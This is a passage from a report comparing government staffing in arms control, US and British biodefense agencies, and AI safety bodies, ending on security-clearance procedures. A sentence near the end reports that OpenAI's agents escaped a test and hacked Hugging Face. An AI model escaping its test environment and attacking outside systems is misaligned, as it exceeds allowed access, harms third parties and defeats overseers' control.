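The main argument against merging the bureaus is that it leaves fewer senior officials to deal with arms control. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reported that current and former officials expected the government's capacity to fall for this reason. There is also a case for a separate verification bureau, because officials who negotiated a treaty may be reluctant to admit that the other side is breaking it. In 2010, Richard Lugar, then the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations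 Committee, opposed combining negotiation and verification.

Separate organisations can also offer specialists a career in their subject. The State Department tends to reward diplomats for knowing a region rather than a technical subject. In 2004 and 2005, about 12 percent of diplomats in the nonproliferation bureau won promotion each year, compared with 40 percent in the regional bureaus. Only two diplomats in the merged bureau won promotion between 2006 and 2008. Civil servants can stay in the subject longer, but Schwartz and Wier write that special envoys from outside the bureaus have often led the important negotiations and sometimes ignored the experts' advice.

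ACDA's record suggests that a separate agency would not solve this by itself, since ACDA had no formal programme for advancing its career staff. Changing the promotion rules might do more. A departmental task force formed in 2006 proposed requiring diplomats to work in a specialised bureau, such as one for arms control, before they could reach the senior ranks. Three years later the department had not acted on the proposal.

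## US biodefense agencies and what auditors found about their staffing

Biodefense is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. No single US agency is in charge of it. The health, homeland security, defense and agriculture departments each employ their own experts. Auditors found that several of these agencies had too few specialists or did not know how many they needed. In 2025 and 2026, the government cut or reorganised most of them.

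### The main employers

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) leads the health department's response to emergencies and manages the Strategic National Stockpile, a multibillion-dollar store of drugs, vaccines and supplies. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies and universities to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and tests for a pandemic or an attack). In August 2026, for example, nine teams won $2.5 million each to work on antiviral drugs, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). BARDA therefore needs people who can judge proposals and manage contracts more than it needs laboratory scientists.

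The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) watches for outbreaks and helps state and local health departments control them. It employs and trains outbreak investigators, known as "disease detectives," through its Epidemic Intelligence Service.

A countermeasure usually passes through several agencies. According to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security works with intelligence agencies to identify threats, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds early research. BARDA supports later development, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that the product is safe and effective. ASPR concludes that no agency could do this alone, so a staff shortage at one can delay the work of all the others.

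Until 2026, Homeland Security also had an Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction. It bought detection equipment and trained state and local officials to deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A separate Homeland Security laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, supports intelligence assessments and helps trace the source of biological attacks.

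The armed forces have their own laboratories. The best known, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, develops vaccines and treatments for diseases that could threaten troops. *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Defense Department signed an agreement with NIH in September 2026 to advance medical countermeasures. It is unclear how the recent cuts affected the military laboratories' staff.

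The Agriculture Department owns the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas. Its scientists will study foreign animal diseases such as foot-and-mouth disease, including some that also kill people, such as Nipah virus. The facility will be the first US laboratory able to keep cattle and other large livestock at the highest level of containment.

The White House coordinates these departments with a small staff. By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people there worked on biological security, three former officials told the Philadelphia Inquirer (*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, 2026). Cuts early in President Trump's second term depleted the team's expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to rebuild its defences, partly because officials feared that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create.

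### How COVID-19 enlarged the preparedness office

Biodefense agencies tend to grow on emergency money and shrink when it runs out. The best-documented case is ASPR's growth during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Congress gave the health department about $484 billion in emergency funds. ASPR had 1,055 staff in September 2019 and 1,856 three years later, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), which is based on the agency's staff records and interviews with its personnel officials.

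Of the 801 additional staff, 479 were contractors and 226 were permanent federal employees. Most of the rest were temporary appointees or on loan. Officials told GAO that they used contractors to grow quickly and paid them from the emergency funds, so they expected the number to fall as the money ran out. Contractors made up 89 percent of the staff in a new office for developing and distributing COVID-19 vaccines, and 75 percent in another that worked on medical supply chains. When their contracts end, the agency loses much of its practical experience of buying vaccines in a crisis.

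ASPR also hired permanent specialists. It had 30 biologists in 2019 and 92 in 2022, and its acquisitions staff grew from 40 to 90. But a study for the agency in April 2022 found that it needed another 165 contracting specialists and 431 officials to monitor contracts. Monitoring is often a part-time duty, so filling the 431 monitoring roles may not take 431 extra people, but the agency still had far more contracts than its staff could properly supervise.

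Slow hiring made temporary staff more attractive. ASPR had no authority to hire its own employees until September 2023 and paid other agencies to do it. The health department's central hiring office once took 170 days to fill a post but had cut this to 106 days by August 2023. The fastest of ASPR's hiring partners, the Office of Personnel Management, took 72 days. COVID-19 went from the first reports in Wuhan to a declared pandemic in about the same time, so an agency that begins hiring when an outbreak starts will get most of its permanent staff too late.

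GAO mainly criticised ASPR for reorganising in February 2023 without first working out what skills it needed. Individual managers asked for posts, and finance officials checked whether the budget could pay for them. GAO made four recommendations to ASPR: set goals for a new in-house hiring office, plan how to recruit that office's staff, identify the parts of the agency that most needed a workforce study, and assess the skills of the whole agency. The health department agreed with the last two and took no position on the first two.

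GAO now lists all four as implemented. However, ASPR completed its agency-wide assessment in March 2025, the same month that the health department announced it would move ASPR into the CDC. The new hiring office was supposed to recruit 38 people and had filled 23 posts by April 2025. Ten more candidates had accepted offers, but the government withdrew those offers because of the hiring freeze. GAO credited ASPR with meeting 86 percent of its target, which appears to include those ten candidates; without them, the figure is 61 percent.

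### Responders who already have jobs

ASPR can also expand in an emergency by calling up doctors, nurses, paramedics and others who normally work outside the federal government and become federal employees only when called. It had 4,239 of them on its rolls in February 2023. During the 2017 hurricanes it had too few, and the health department had to ask the Defense Department for medical staff, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

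GAO examined this system in an audit that ended in June 2020. It made five recommendations, including that ASPR set a target for the number and skills of its responders and check whether their training worked. The health department agreed with all five but had carried out only one by November 2023.

A pandemic strains this system more than a hurricane does. After a hurricane, ASPR can bring nurses from states the storm missed. In a pandemic, hospitals everywhere may need their own nurses at the same time, so calling up nurses may add little to the total number treating patients.

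### The cuts at the health department

In February 2025 the government began dismissing probationary staff across the health department, including at ASPR. About 750 CDC employees received termination letters, according to NPR figures quoted by CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. In March the department announced 10,000 layoffs, including 2,400 at the CDC (MichBio, *The Department of Health and Human Services to Make Significant Workforce Cuts*). Others left before they could lose their jobs. By June more than 500 CDC employees had retired, about 180 had taken a buyout and more than 400 had accepted paid leave until they resigned (Government Executive, 2025).

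The department soon reversed some of the layoffs, and hundreds of employees returned. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, admitted that the department had cut more than 2,000 employees by mistake, according to BioSpace's *HHS cuts and rehires by the numbers*.

The department did something similar during the government shutdown that October. It sent layoff notices to about 1,300 CDC staff on a Friday night and withdrew about 700 of them the next day, leaving about 600 people laid off. Hundreds of disease detectives were among those reinstated, according to Swenson and Aleccia (2025), in *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs*. A department spokesman said the 700 had received incorrect notices and "were never separated" from the agency, BioSpace's *Chaos at CDC Continues as Hundreds Fired, Rehired* reported. A union representative said the CDC had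 lost about 3,000 people since January and had another 1,300 on paid leave, according to Scientific American's *CDC Cuts Threaten Public Health Nationwide, Fired Employees Say* (2025).

Federal personnel data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* show the combined effect of layoffs, resignations and rehiring:

| Agency | Staff in fiscal 2024 | Staff in December 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
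| CDC | 12,820 | 9,769 | −24% |
| FDA | 20,912 | 16,602 | −21% |
| NIH | 21,097 | 17,070 | −19% |
| ASPR | 5,123 | 4,679 | −9% |
| Whole health department | 92,620 | 75,134 | −19% |

The ASPR figures are not comparable with GAO's count of 1,856, because federal personnel data normally exclude contractors and in this case probably include the part-time responders. ASPR had 882 permanent employees in 2022 and 4,239 responders in early 2023, a total of 5,121, which is almost exactly the figure for 2024. If the data do include responders, the loss of 444 people could be mostly responders who left the rolls, which would do limited damage, or it could include up to half of the permanent staff.

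Even after rehiring, the CDC had 26.7 percent fewer staff in February 2026 than in September 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*. The number of career senior executives at the agency fell by 42.9 percent from December 2024. The CDC had a Senate-confirmed director for less than a month in the year and a half to August 2026. With so few experienced leaders left, the agency would struggle to train replacements quickly even if it could hire them.

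The Partnership, a nonprofit that campaigns for a stronger civil service, links the cuts to slower responses to disease. The CDC laboratory that identifies parasitic outbreaks lost 9 of its 11 staff in 2025. In summer 2026, during an outbreak of the food-borne parasite cyclospora, the agency had its longest delay in reporting cases in 15 years. Cuts to funding for laboratory equipment also contributed to the delay. Cyclospora is not a catastrophic threat, but the case shows that a national capability can depend on about a dozen people.

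The plan to move ASPR into the CDC had apparently not gone ahead by autumn 2026. In October, ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) still described the agency as a separate part of the health department. It also invited outside experts to apply to two advisory committees, though these advisers cannot do the work of the staff ASPR lost.

### Whether some posts were duplicates

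The health department said it was closing "wasteful and duplicative entities" and returning its workforce to about its size at the end of Trump's first term. The department had grown from about 82,000 people in 2020 to 92,000 in 2024, and the CDC from about 13,000 to 15,000, according to Powers Health's *700 CDC layoffs reversed amid backlash over cuts to disease response teams* (2025).

The work of the CDC and ASPR overlaps in places, as each runs a programme that helps states and cities prepare for health emergencies. In 2026 GAO interviewed officials in eight jurisdictions and made five recommendations, including that the Department of Health and Human Services set up a way to coordinate the two programmes. The department agreed with all five. Responsibility for the national stockpile also moved from the CDC to ASPR in 2018. Someone designing the system from scratch might well put all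 of this in one agency.

ASPR built its own hiring office because it was unhappy with the department's central one, but by the time the new office started work, the central one had become faster and more familiar with ASPR's needs. GAO noted that ASPR could not explain how its own office would use pay and hiring powers differently from the central one.

However, the way the department made the cuts suggests that duplication was not the main criterion. If officials had checked which posts duplicated others, they probably would not have withdrawn more than half of the October notices within a day. The department's spokesman said the agencies had designated all the recipients "non-essential", but during a shutdown that label normally means the work can wait until funding returns, not that nobody needs it.

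The cuts also went further than the stated aim. They more than reversed the health department's growth during the COVID-19 years, leaving it with about 7,000 fewer people by December 2025 than in 2020. The CDC's 24 percent loss would reduce its earlier total of 15,000 to about 11,400, also below its size before the pandemic.

### The end of Homeland Security's weapons office

The Department of Homeland Security created the Office of Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction, which has since closed, in 2018 by merging two offices. A year later, it ranked last of more than 400 federal units for employee satisfaction. FEDweek reported that the office's own inquiry found that one cause was a clash between the cultures of the merged offices.

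In April 2022 GAO published an audit of the office, based on the office's plans and staff surveys and on interviews with its partners, including state and local officials in 15 jurisdictions. GAO found that the office had taken steps to improve morale. It made four recommendations, mostly about other matters, such as reconsidering how the office bought radiation detectors and planning regular meetings with local partners. Homeland Security agreed with all four. But GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) reported that the office still had problems with morale.

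The office's legal authority expired in December 2023, after Senator Rand Paul held up its renewal. Its director, Mary Ellen Callahan, said the threat of closure had created "a great deal of uncertainty". She told a House subcommittee that the office had lost 24 of its roughly 240 employees between October and February, according to Federal News Network. NNSA typically lost about the same share of its federal staff in a full year, so this office was losing people more than twice as fast.

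In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. That year the administration proposed to break up the office, and Congress agreed in the spending law for fiscal 2026. The office's staff, money and duties were divided among other parts of the department, with the training group going to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close*. A career civil servant now coordinates the work, which an assistant secretary used to lead.

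Unlike the CDC layoffs, this reorganisation was meant to keep the staff in government, although it is unclear how many stayed. They may have to move again, because the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposes a separate office for the same work in the department's cybersecurity agency, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. If Congress agrees, some employees could see their office lose its legal authority, close and reopen under another agency within about four years.

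Homeland Security has meanwhile started to build up biological detection elsewhere in the department. In September 2026 its science directorate announced plans for large investments in biosurveillance, which means monitoring the environment and population for signs of a dangerous pathogen. The directorate wants new testing sites and new internal posts to lead the work (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). Some of the people who left the old office would probably have suited those posts.

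### The Kansas laboratory

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) shows that a shortage of usable buildings can limit a field as much as a shortage of people. The Department of Homeland Security built it for $1.25 billion to replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, New York. Homeland Security had planned to staff NBAF mostly with contractors, but the government transferred the project to the Agriculture Department, which chose to use mainly federal employees.

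GAO's *National Bio and Agro-defense Facility* (2020) examined the transfer and the staffing plans, and found little to criticise. The Agriculture Department had identified the skills it needed and met its 2019 hiring goals by filling 109 posts. It planned to employ 421 people by 2025, with 135 in the science programme and about twice as many, 286, to run and maintain the building.

Because some Plum Island experts did not plan to move to Kansas, the department set up a graduate training programme to replace them, and 16 students had enrolled by June 2020. GAO reported that the department expected to have approval to work with dangerous pathogens by December 2022, although the pandemic was already delaying construction.

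That approval is still missing. The Agriculture Department's inspector general visited in September 2025 and found that the high-containment laboratories were not operating (USDA OIG, *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design*, July 2026). Homeland Security had handed over the building in February 2024 without complete evidence that its safety systems worked as intended. Contractors later found several problems, including with air pressure and room seals. Repairs, new tests and running laboratories that could not be used for their purpose had cost at least $75.8 million by April 2026.

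The department agreed with all three of the inspector general's recommendations. It promised to finish testing the second-highest-level laboratories by the end of 2026 and to complete repairs by June 2027. It also promised a timetable for the highest-level laboratory by September 2026. It hopes to get approval to work with dangerous pathogens in the second-highest-level laboratories in spring 2027, more than four years later than planned.

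The department stopped research at Plum Island in 2025, although diagnostic work continued there. Its scientists do not yet have full use of the new laboratory. Hiring more scientists now would therefore add less to research than hiring the engineers and safety specialists who can get the new laboratory approved.

The 2025 cuts affected those support staff too. An anonymous source told Seaton and Moser, two local journalists, that in February the department dismissed at least 28 people at the site, including microbiologists and workers who handled glassware and laundry from the containment areas. The department then tried to rehire some of them, and about a dozen ultimately lost their jobs. It told KSHB 41, a Kansas City television station, that the dozen had mainly administrative roles and were not essential to the laboratory. Both accounts could be right, since the department may have taken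 back the scientists first. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, later called the episode "an imperfect process" (Moser 2025, *USDA secretary says cuts at NBAF were part of ‘imperfect process’*).

The hiring freeze may have done more harm. In November 2025 Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas asked Rollins to exempt the laboratory from it. Moran (2025) warned that a lack of scientific and operational staff would hold the laboratory back, and praised existing employees for speeding up the repairs. The freeze covered federal posts, so Homeland Security's original plan to use contractors might have protected the laboratory, as a similar arrangement protected the nuclear weapons laboratories.

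The CDC and the Agriculture Department jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, whose small group of specialists inspects and approves every US laboratory that works with the most dangerous pathogens. In 2017 GAO found gaps in the programme's workforce and training, and recommended a joint plan for its staffing. Some laboratories had waited a year or more for approval of major changes to their buildings. If the programme has too few inspectors, a new laboratory may be unable to start work even when it is funded, staffed and built.

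### The next increase in money

The agencies want another large expansion. In a joint budget published in July 2026, they requested $53.3 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. The figures are the agencies' professional judgement of what they need, and Congress has not agreed to them. BARDA would receive $13.7 billion in 2027, up from $1.8 billion in 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. It would then receive $8.5 billion in 2028 and $11 billion in 2029.

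BARDA would struggle to spend almost eight times as much money well in a single year. Companies do most of the research, so it would not need eight times as many scientists, but its staff would still have to choose the projects, negotiate the contracts and notice when a company is failing. ASPR was already short of contracting staff in 2022, even though it had pandemic money to pay them. If the new money arrives all at once, the agency will probably fill the gaps with contractors again and lose them when the budget falls. A smaller increase that Congress guaranteed for several years would give it time to recruit and train permanent staff.

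## Headcounts in the three fields compared

The difference in government-funded staff between nuclear and AI risks depends on whom one counts. The US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants employ about 60,000 people, more than a thousand times as many as the US AI testing centre, which employs about 35. But a wider comparison also includes the EU's AI Office, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the British health and nuclear agencies.

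### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The other 73 worked in the remaining four teams, so the total overstates how many people oversee advanced models.

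Other reports give slightly different numbers for the safety team. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that the Commission told the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article from September that put the figure at about 40. Rounding and ordinary turnover could explain all these differences.

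The Commission also wants 38 more people for the whole office, the same number as are on the existing safety team. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was already adding them, but Soares found that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so they should not be counted yet.

Low pay, a slow hiring process and pressure to represent the member states have held back recruitment at the EU AI Office, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

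### The IAEA and the British agencies

The IAEA checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and promotes nuclear power and nuclear medicine. It has about 2,500 staff (The Parliament Magazine, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*), but only about 350 are inspectors (heise online, *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*).

An official figure falls between the two. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports 1,136 professional staff in regular posts in June 2025. This total excludes support staff and 280 consultants, but includes people who work on medicine, power and administration.

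The UK Health Security Agency had 5,919 people on its payroll in July 2026, or 5,648 full-time equivalents, according to DHSC's *workforce management information July 2026* (2026). It had only 24 temporary staff and contractors, whereas the US preparedness office ASPR relied heavily on contractors during the pandemic. The British agency protects the public from infectious diseases and from chemical, radiological and environmental hazards (UKHSA, 2025). Many of its staff therefore deal with everyday threats to health, so its total overstates the number of biodefense experts.

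A separate body, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, does Britain's military research on biological weapons and also works on many other technologies. The Atomic Weapons Establishment supplies the UK's warheads and supports efforts to reduce nuclear threats, according to AWE (2026).

### The employers in one table

| Employer | Date | Number | What the number counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
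| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | over 100 | Technical staff only | DSIT |
| US AI testing centre | 2026 | 30 to 40 | All staff, estimated from its budget and a comparison with the UK | Transformer and IFP |
| EU AI Office | July 2026 | 145 | All staff | Soares |
| NNSA | Fiscal 2026 | 1,846 | Federal full-time equivalents, without naval reactor staff and transport agents | Department of Energy |
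| NNSA laboratories and plants | 2026 | about 60,000 | Contractor staff of every kind | Department of Energy |
| State Department arms-control bureaus | November 2008 | 434 | Posts, including contractors and vacancies | GAO |
| IAEA | 2020s | about 2,500 | All staff | The Parliament Magazine |
| IAEA | June 2025 | 1,136 | Professional staff in regular posts | IAEA |
| CDC | December 2025 | 9,769 | Federal staff with any duties | Becker's Hospital Review |
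| ASPR | December 2025 | 4,679 | Federal staff, probably including part-time responders | Becker's Hospital Review |
| ASPR | September 2022 | 1,856 | Staff including contractors, without responders | GAO |
| UK Health Security Agency | July 2026 | 5,919 | Payroll staff with any duties | DHSC |

The UK institute's total headcount is missing because the government publishes only the number of technical staff. In early 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that the institute "seems to" have reached more than 150 staff. His number is only a rough guide because he hedged it and was arguing for a larger AI Office at the time. It is consistent with the institute having more than 100 technical staff in 2026, plus policy and operations teams.

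### Three ways of counting

The next table gives the total headcount of the employers in each field under three definitions. The totals are rough, and the nuclear and biodefense figures are somewhat too low because they leave out the Atomic Weapons Establishment and the military laboratories.

| Who counts | AI | Biodefense | Nuclear | Biodefense staff per AI employee | Nuclear staff per AI employee |
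| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone employed | 330 | 20,400 | 64,300 | 62 | 195 |
| Technical specialists | 155 | 5,900 | 11,300 to 24,700 | 38 | 73 to 159 |
| People who mainly try to prevent a catastrophe, without warhead work | 220 | 1,900 to 3,400 | 6,100 | 9 to 15 | 28 |

These totals count everyone employed. The AI total combines 150 people at the UK institute, 145 at the EU AI Office and 35 at the US centre. The biodefense total covers the CDC, ASPR and the UK Health Security Agency, and the nuclear total covers the NNSA, its contractors and the IAEA. The State Department's bureaus are too small to make a visible difference.

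The AI figure for technical specialists is based on assumed counts of 100 at the UK institute, 30 at the US centre and 25 in the EU's safety team. The nuclear figure is much less certain. The weapons sites had 10,200 critically skilled workers in fiscal 2003, about 39 percent of their staff. If that share still held, they would now have over 23,000. The range in the table runs from the 2003 count to this estimate, with the IAEA's professional staff added to both.

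Biodefense agencies do not publish a comparable figure. The British data classify staff by grade instead of profession, and 37 percent of the UK Health Security Agency's staff are in the senior civil service or the two grades below it. Applying that share to the CDC's staff and adding ASPR's 92 biologists gives about 5,900 people. This estimate uses seniority as a proxy for expertise, so it wrongly includes senior accountants and excludes junior virologists.

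**Preventing catastrophe.** The AI figure covers everyone at the UK institute and the US centre, but only the safety team at the EU AI Office. The nuclear figure includes the roughly 5,500 people who may work on NNSA's nonproliferation and counterterrorism programmes, the IAEA's inspectors, and 286 State Department officials, a count from 2008. The lower biodefense figure is ASPR's 2022 workforce. The higher one assumes that a tenth of the staff at the CDC and the British agency also work mainly on catastrophic outbreaks, but the true share could be quite different.

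The nuclear workforce is therefore 195 times as large as the AI workforce under the broadest definition and 28 times as large under the narrowest. These ratios exclude warhead staff, on the assumption that their work does not mainly prevent catastrophe. People who believe that deterrence prevents nuclear war would include them, and better personnel data would not settle this disagreement. Including them raises the nuclear total to about 62,500 and the ratio to 284.

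### The workforce outside government

The newest available count of people working on AI safety, from September 2025, is about 1,100, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. For the 2025 count, the author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated each one's full-time equivalent staff from its website. For organisations with broader interests, the author guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety.

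The count is too high in some places and too low in others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. A Cambridge institute is listed with 25 people, but by its own estimate perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. One organisation appears twice, first with 10 staff and then with 40. The count mostly omits people who study AI safety in ordinary university departments or companies.

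The count's largest error is probably in its figure for the AI companies. It gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 105 people between them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March 2026, estimated that those three companies and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI. The estimate does not define safety work, so it may include people who deal with abusive users or offensive content.

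Using the larger company figure raises the whole field to almost 1,400. The 2025 count included 135 people at the UK, US and EU bodies, which leaves about 1,240 elsewhere. Replacing those 135 with the 220 government staff from the narrowest definition above gives the three bodies about 15 percent of the field, compared with 12 percent in the original count. Neither estimate includes many people at other national institutes. The 2025 count has 10 at the China AI Safety and Development Association and none at Japan's institute.

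The share of nuclear weapons experts who work in government depends on how contractors' employees are counted. The federal government directly employs only about 3 percent of NNSA's workforce, but it funds nearly all of it, since the contractors exist to run government sites. Independent arms-control groups are tiny in comparison. AI safety researchers can choose between a government, a company and a nonprofit, but warhead designers have no employer in their own country outside the government-funded weapons program.

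Biodefense is harder to divide because companies, universities and hospitals do much of the work. There seems to be no recent count of how many of their staff work mainly on catastrophic outbreaks.

### Growth in percent and in people

Small organisations can grow very quickly in percentage terms without taking in many people.

| Workforce | Period | Change in number | Average change per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
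| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | May 2024 to spring 2026 | 30 to 100 | 35 people, or 83% |
| EU AI Office, all staff | Early 2025 to July 2026 | 85 to 145 | 40 people, or 43% |
| ASPR, including contractors | September 2019 to September 2022 | 1,055 to 1,856 | 267 people, or 21% |
| NNSA contractors | Fiscal 2019 to 2022 | 52,500 to 59,400 | 2,300 people, or 4% |
| IAEA professional staff | June 2023 to June 2025 | 1,190 to 1,136 | −27 people, or −2% |

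The starting figure for the AI Office comes from Voss. The nuclear laboratories and plants had the lowest positive growth rate in the table, but they added more people in two months than the UK institute and the AI Office together added in a year. At their present size, 3 percent growth would add 1,800 jobs, compared with about 100 if the UK institute doubled its technical staff.

Net growth also leaves out replacement hiring. About 8 percent of NNSA's contractor staff leave each year, so the sites must hire roughly 4,800 people a year to stay the same size. Many of these jobs are for guards, machinists or office staff, but the specialist openings alone far outnumber any the AI institutes can offer.

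This is a problem for newcomers to AI safety. Training fellowships in the field were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, mostly junior researchers. The UK institute and the EU AI Office have been adding about 75 people a year between them, and some of those are lawyers or administrators. Even if both doubled their pace, they would have room for fewer than one in ten of the graduates.

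The AI safety field as a whole grew from 400 to 1,100 people between 2022 and 2025, an average of 40 percent a year. Some of that growth may be due to the 2025 count including organisations that the 2022 count missed. A curve fitted to the founding dates and current sizes of the technical organisations suggests growth of 21 percent a year, though it cannot show how individual organisations grew.

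The IAEA has plenty of applicants but not enough money. It received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between 2023 and 2025, but its vacancies rose from 144 to 199 because budget constraints delayed recruitment. The number of consultants rose by 32 over the same period, offsetting more than half of the decline in professional staff. A larger budget could let the agency fill existing posts fairly quickly, while more applicants would help little.

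A large employer can also be shrinking. The CDC lost 3,051 people between fiscal 2024 and December 2025, about nine times as many as the three AI bodies employ combined. It still employed far more people than they did, but it had become a much worse place to look for a new job.

### Whether larger employers are better staffed

A large workforce may simply mean that the work involves dangerous materials and old buildings. In January 2026 a British warhead assembly centre passed an inspection of how its staff planned and supervised operations, according to ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Burghfield* (2026). A nuclear plant needs people to write work plans, supervise each operation, maintain equipment and prepare for such inspections, and few of these people are weapons scientists. The animal disease laboratory in Kansas planned to employ about two people to run the building for every one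 in its science programme.

AI testers need computers and security, but they can rent much of the computing and copy their software almost for free. So a hundred technical staff at an AI institute may include more researchers than several hundred employees at a plant.

Comparing each workforce with an estimate of what it needs is more informative than comparing totals:

- NNSA's contractors generally reached at least 93 percent of their planned staffing.
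- The IAEA had filled 85 percent of its regular professional posts in June 2025.
- NNSA's federal workforce is at 78 percent of what its 2020 study said it would need by now.
- The EU AI Office has 72 people in its safety and compliance teams, or 45 percent of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising advanced models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
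- The US AI centre has about 35 people, or 19 percent of what the Institute for Progress's full version would employ.

The AI bodies look much worse staffed by this measure, but the targets are not equally demanding. The IAEA's figure is based on existing posts, while the two AI targets come from think tanks that want governments to do more. NNSA's contractors set goals they expect to meet. NNSA itself has about fifty times as many officials as the US AI centre but still fell well short of its own staffing estimate.

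Workloads are hard to compare too. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, about nine for each of its 350 inspectors, or more if they travel in teams. By mid-2026 the US AI centre had completed over 40 evaluations with about 35 people, while the UK institute had tested more than 30 models with about 100 technical staff. Some evaluations take far longer than others, and the UK institute also does a lot of other research, so the American testers are unlikely to be three times as productive.

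Legal powers change how much a small staff can do. Since August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, and to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The UK institute has more testers but has to ask for access. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement, and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since 35 people could not investigate the whole industry but might be able to examine a few developers closely.

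The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, a gap in the law that another 38 employees at the AI Office would not fix. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July, this exemption made the case hard for the AI Office to pursue, according to Uuk's summary of the New York Times article.

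## Security clearances and the time they add to hiring

Many government posts require a security clearance, which can delay a new employee's start or keep them off the most important work. In mid-2026 the US government took about five months to process a Top Secret clearance, counting only the fastest 90 percent of cases. A delay of a few months makes a modest difference to a nuclear weapons designer, who needs years of further training anyway. But it can waste most of the first half-year for an experienced AI researcher, who may be ready to test models within weeks.

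### From sponsorship to monitoring

An employer has to sponsor a candidate for a clearance, normally for a particular post. The candidate then fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and criminal record. Mistakes at this stage cause delays. Investigators sent back 2.9 percent of US cases in spring 2026, and each took 12.5 days on average to correct, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials responsible for US vetting.

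The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of US background investigations. Most agencies then decide for themselves whether to clear their employees, a step called adjudication, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

In the UK, a central service called UK Security Vetting carries out the checks and makes a recommendation. The department making the appointment remains accountable for it and its risks, as a minister explained in *Public Appointments* (Jarvis, 2026).

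Someone refused a US clearance normally receives written reasons and can reply and appeal. In the UK, existing staff can appeal within their department and then to an independent panel, but the panel does not hear appeals from new recruits.

Checks continue after a clearance is granted. The US has almost entirely replaced periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to possible problems. The UK relies more on formal reviews every seven to ten years and on managers noticing changes in between. Its guidance for clearance holders, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, calls vetting a "snapshot" of a person at one moment.

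### Levels, citizenship and residence

The US has two main clearance levels, Secret and Top Secret. The Energy Department has its own clearances, L and Q, because it controls information about nuclear weapons and materials. L requires the same tier of investigation as Secret, and Q the same as Top Secret.

The main British clearance levels are the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). For an SC, officials check criminal, credit and Security Service records, and interview the candidate only in exceptional cases. For DV, they also review the candidate's finances in full, interview the candidate in detail and question referees, according to the government's *National security vetting* guidance.

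| Clearance | What it gives access to | Citizenship or residence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Secret | Secret information | US citizens, with rare exceptions |
| US Top Secret | Top Secret information | US citizens, with rare exceptions |
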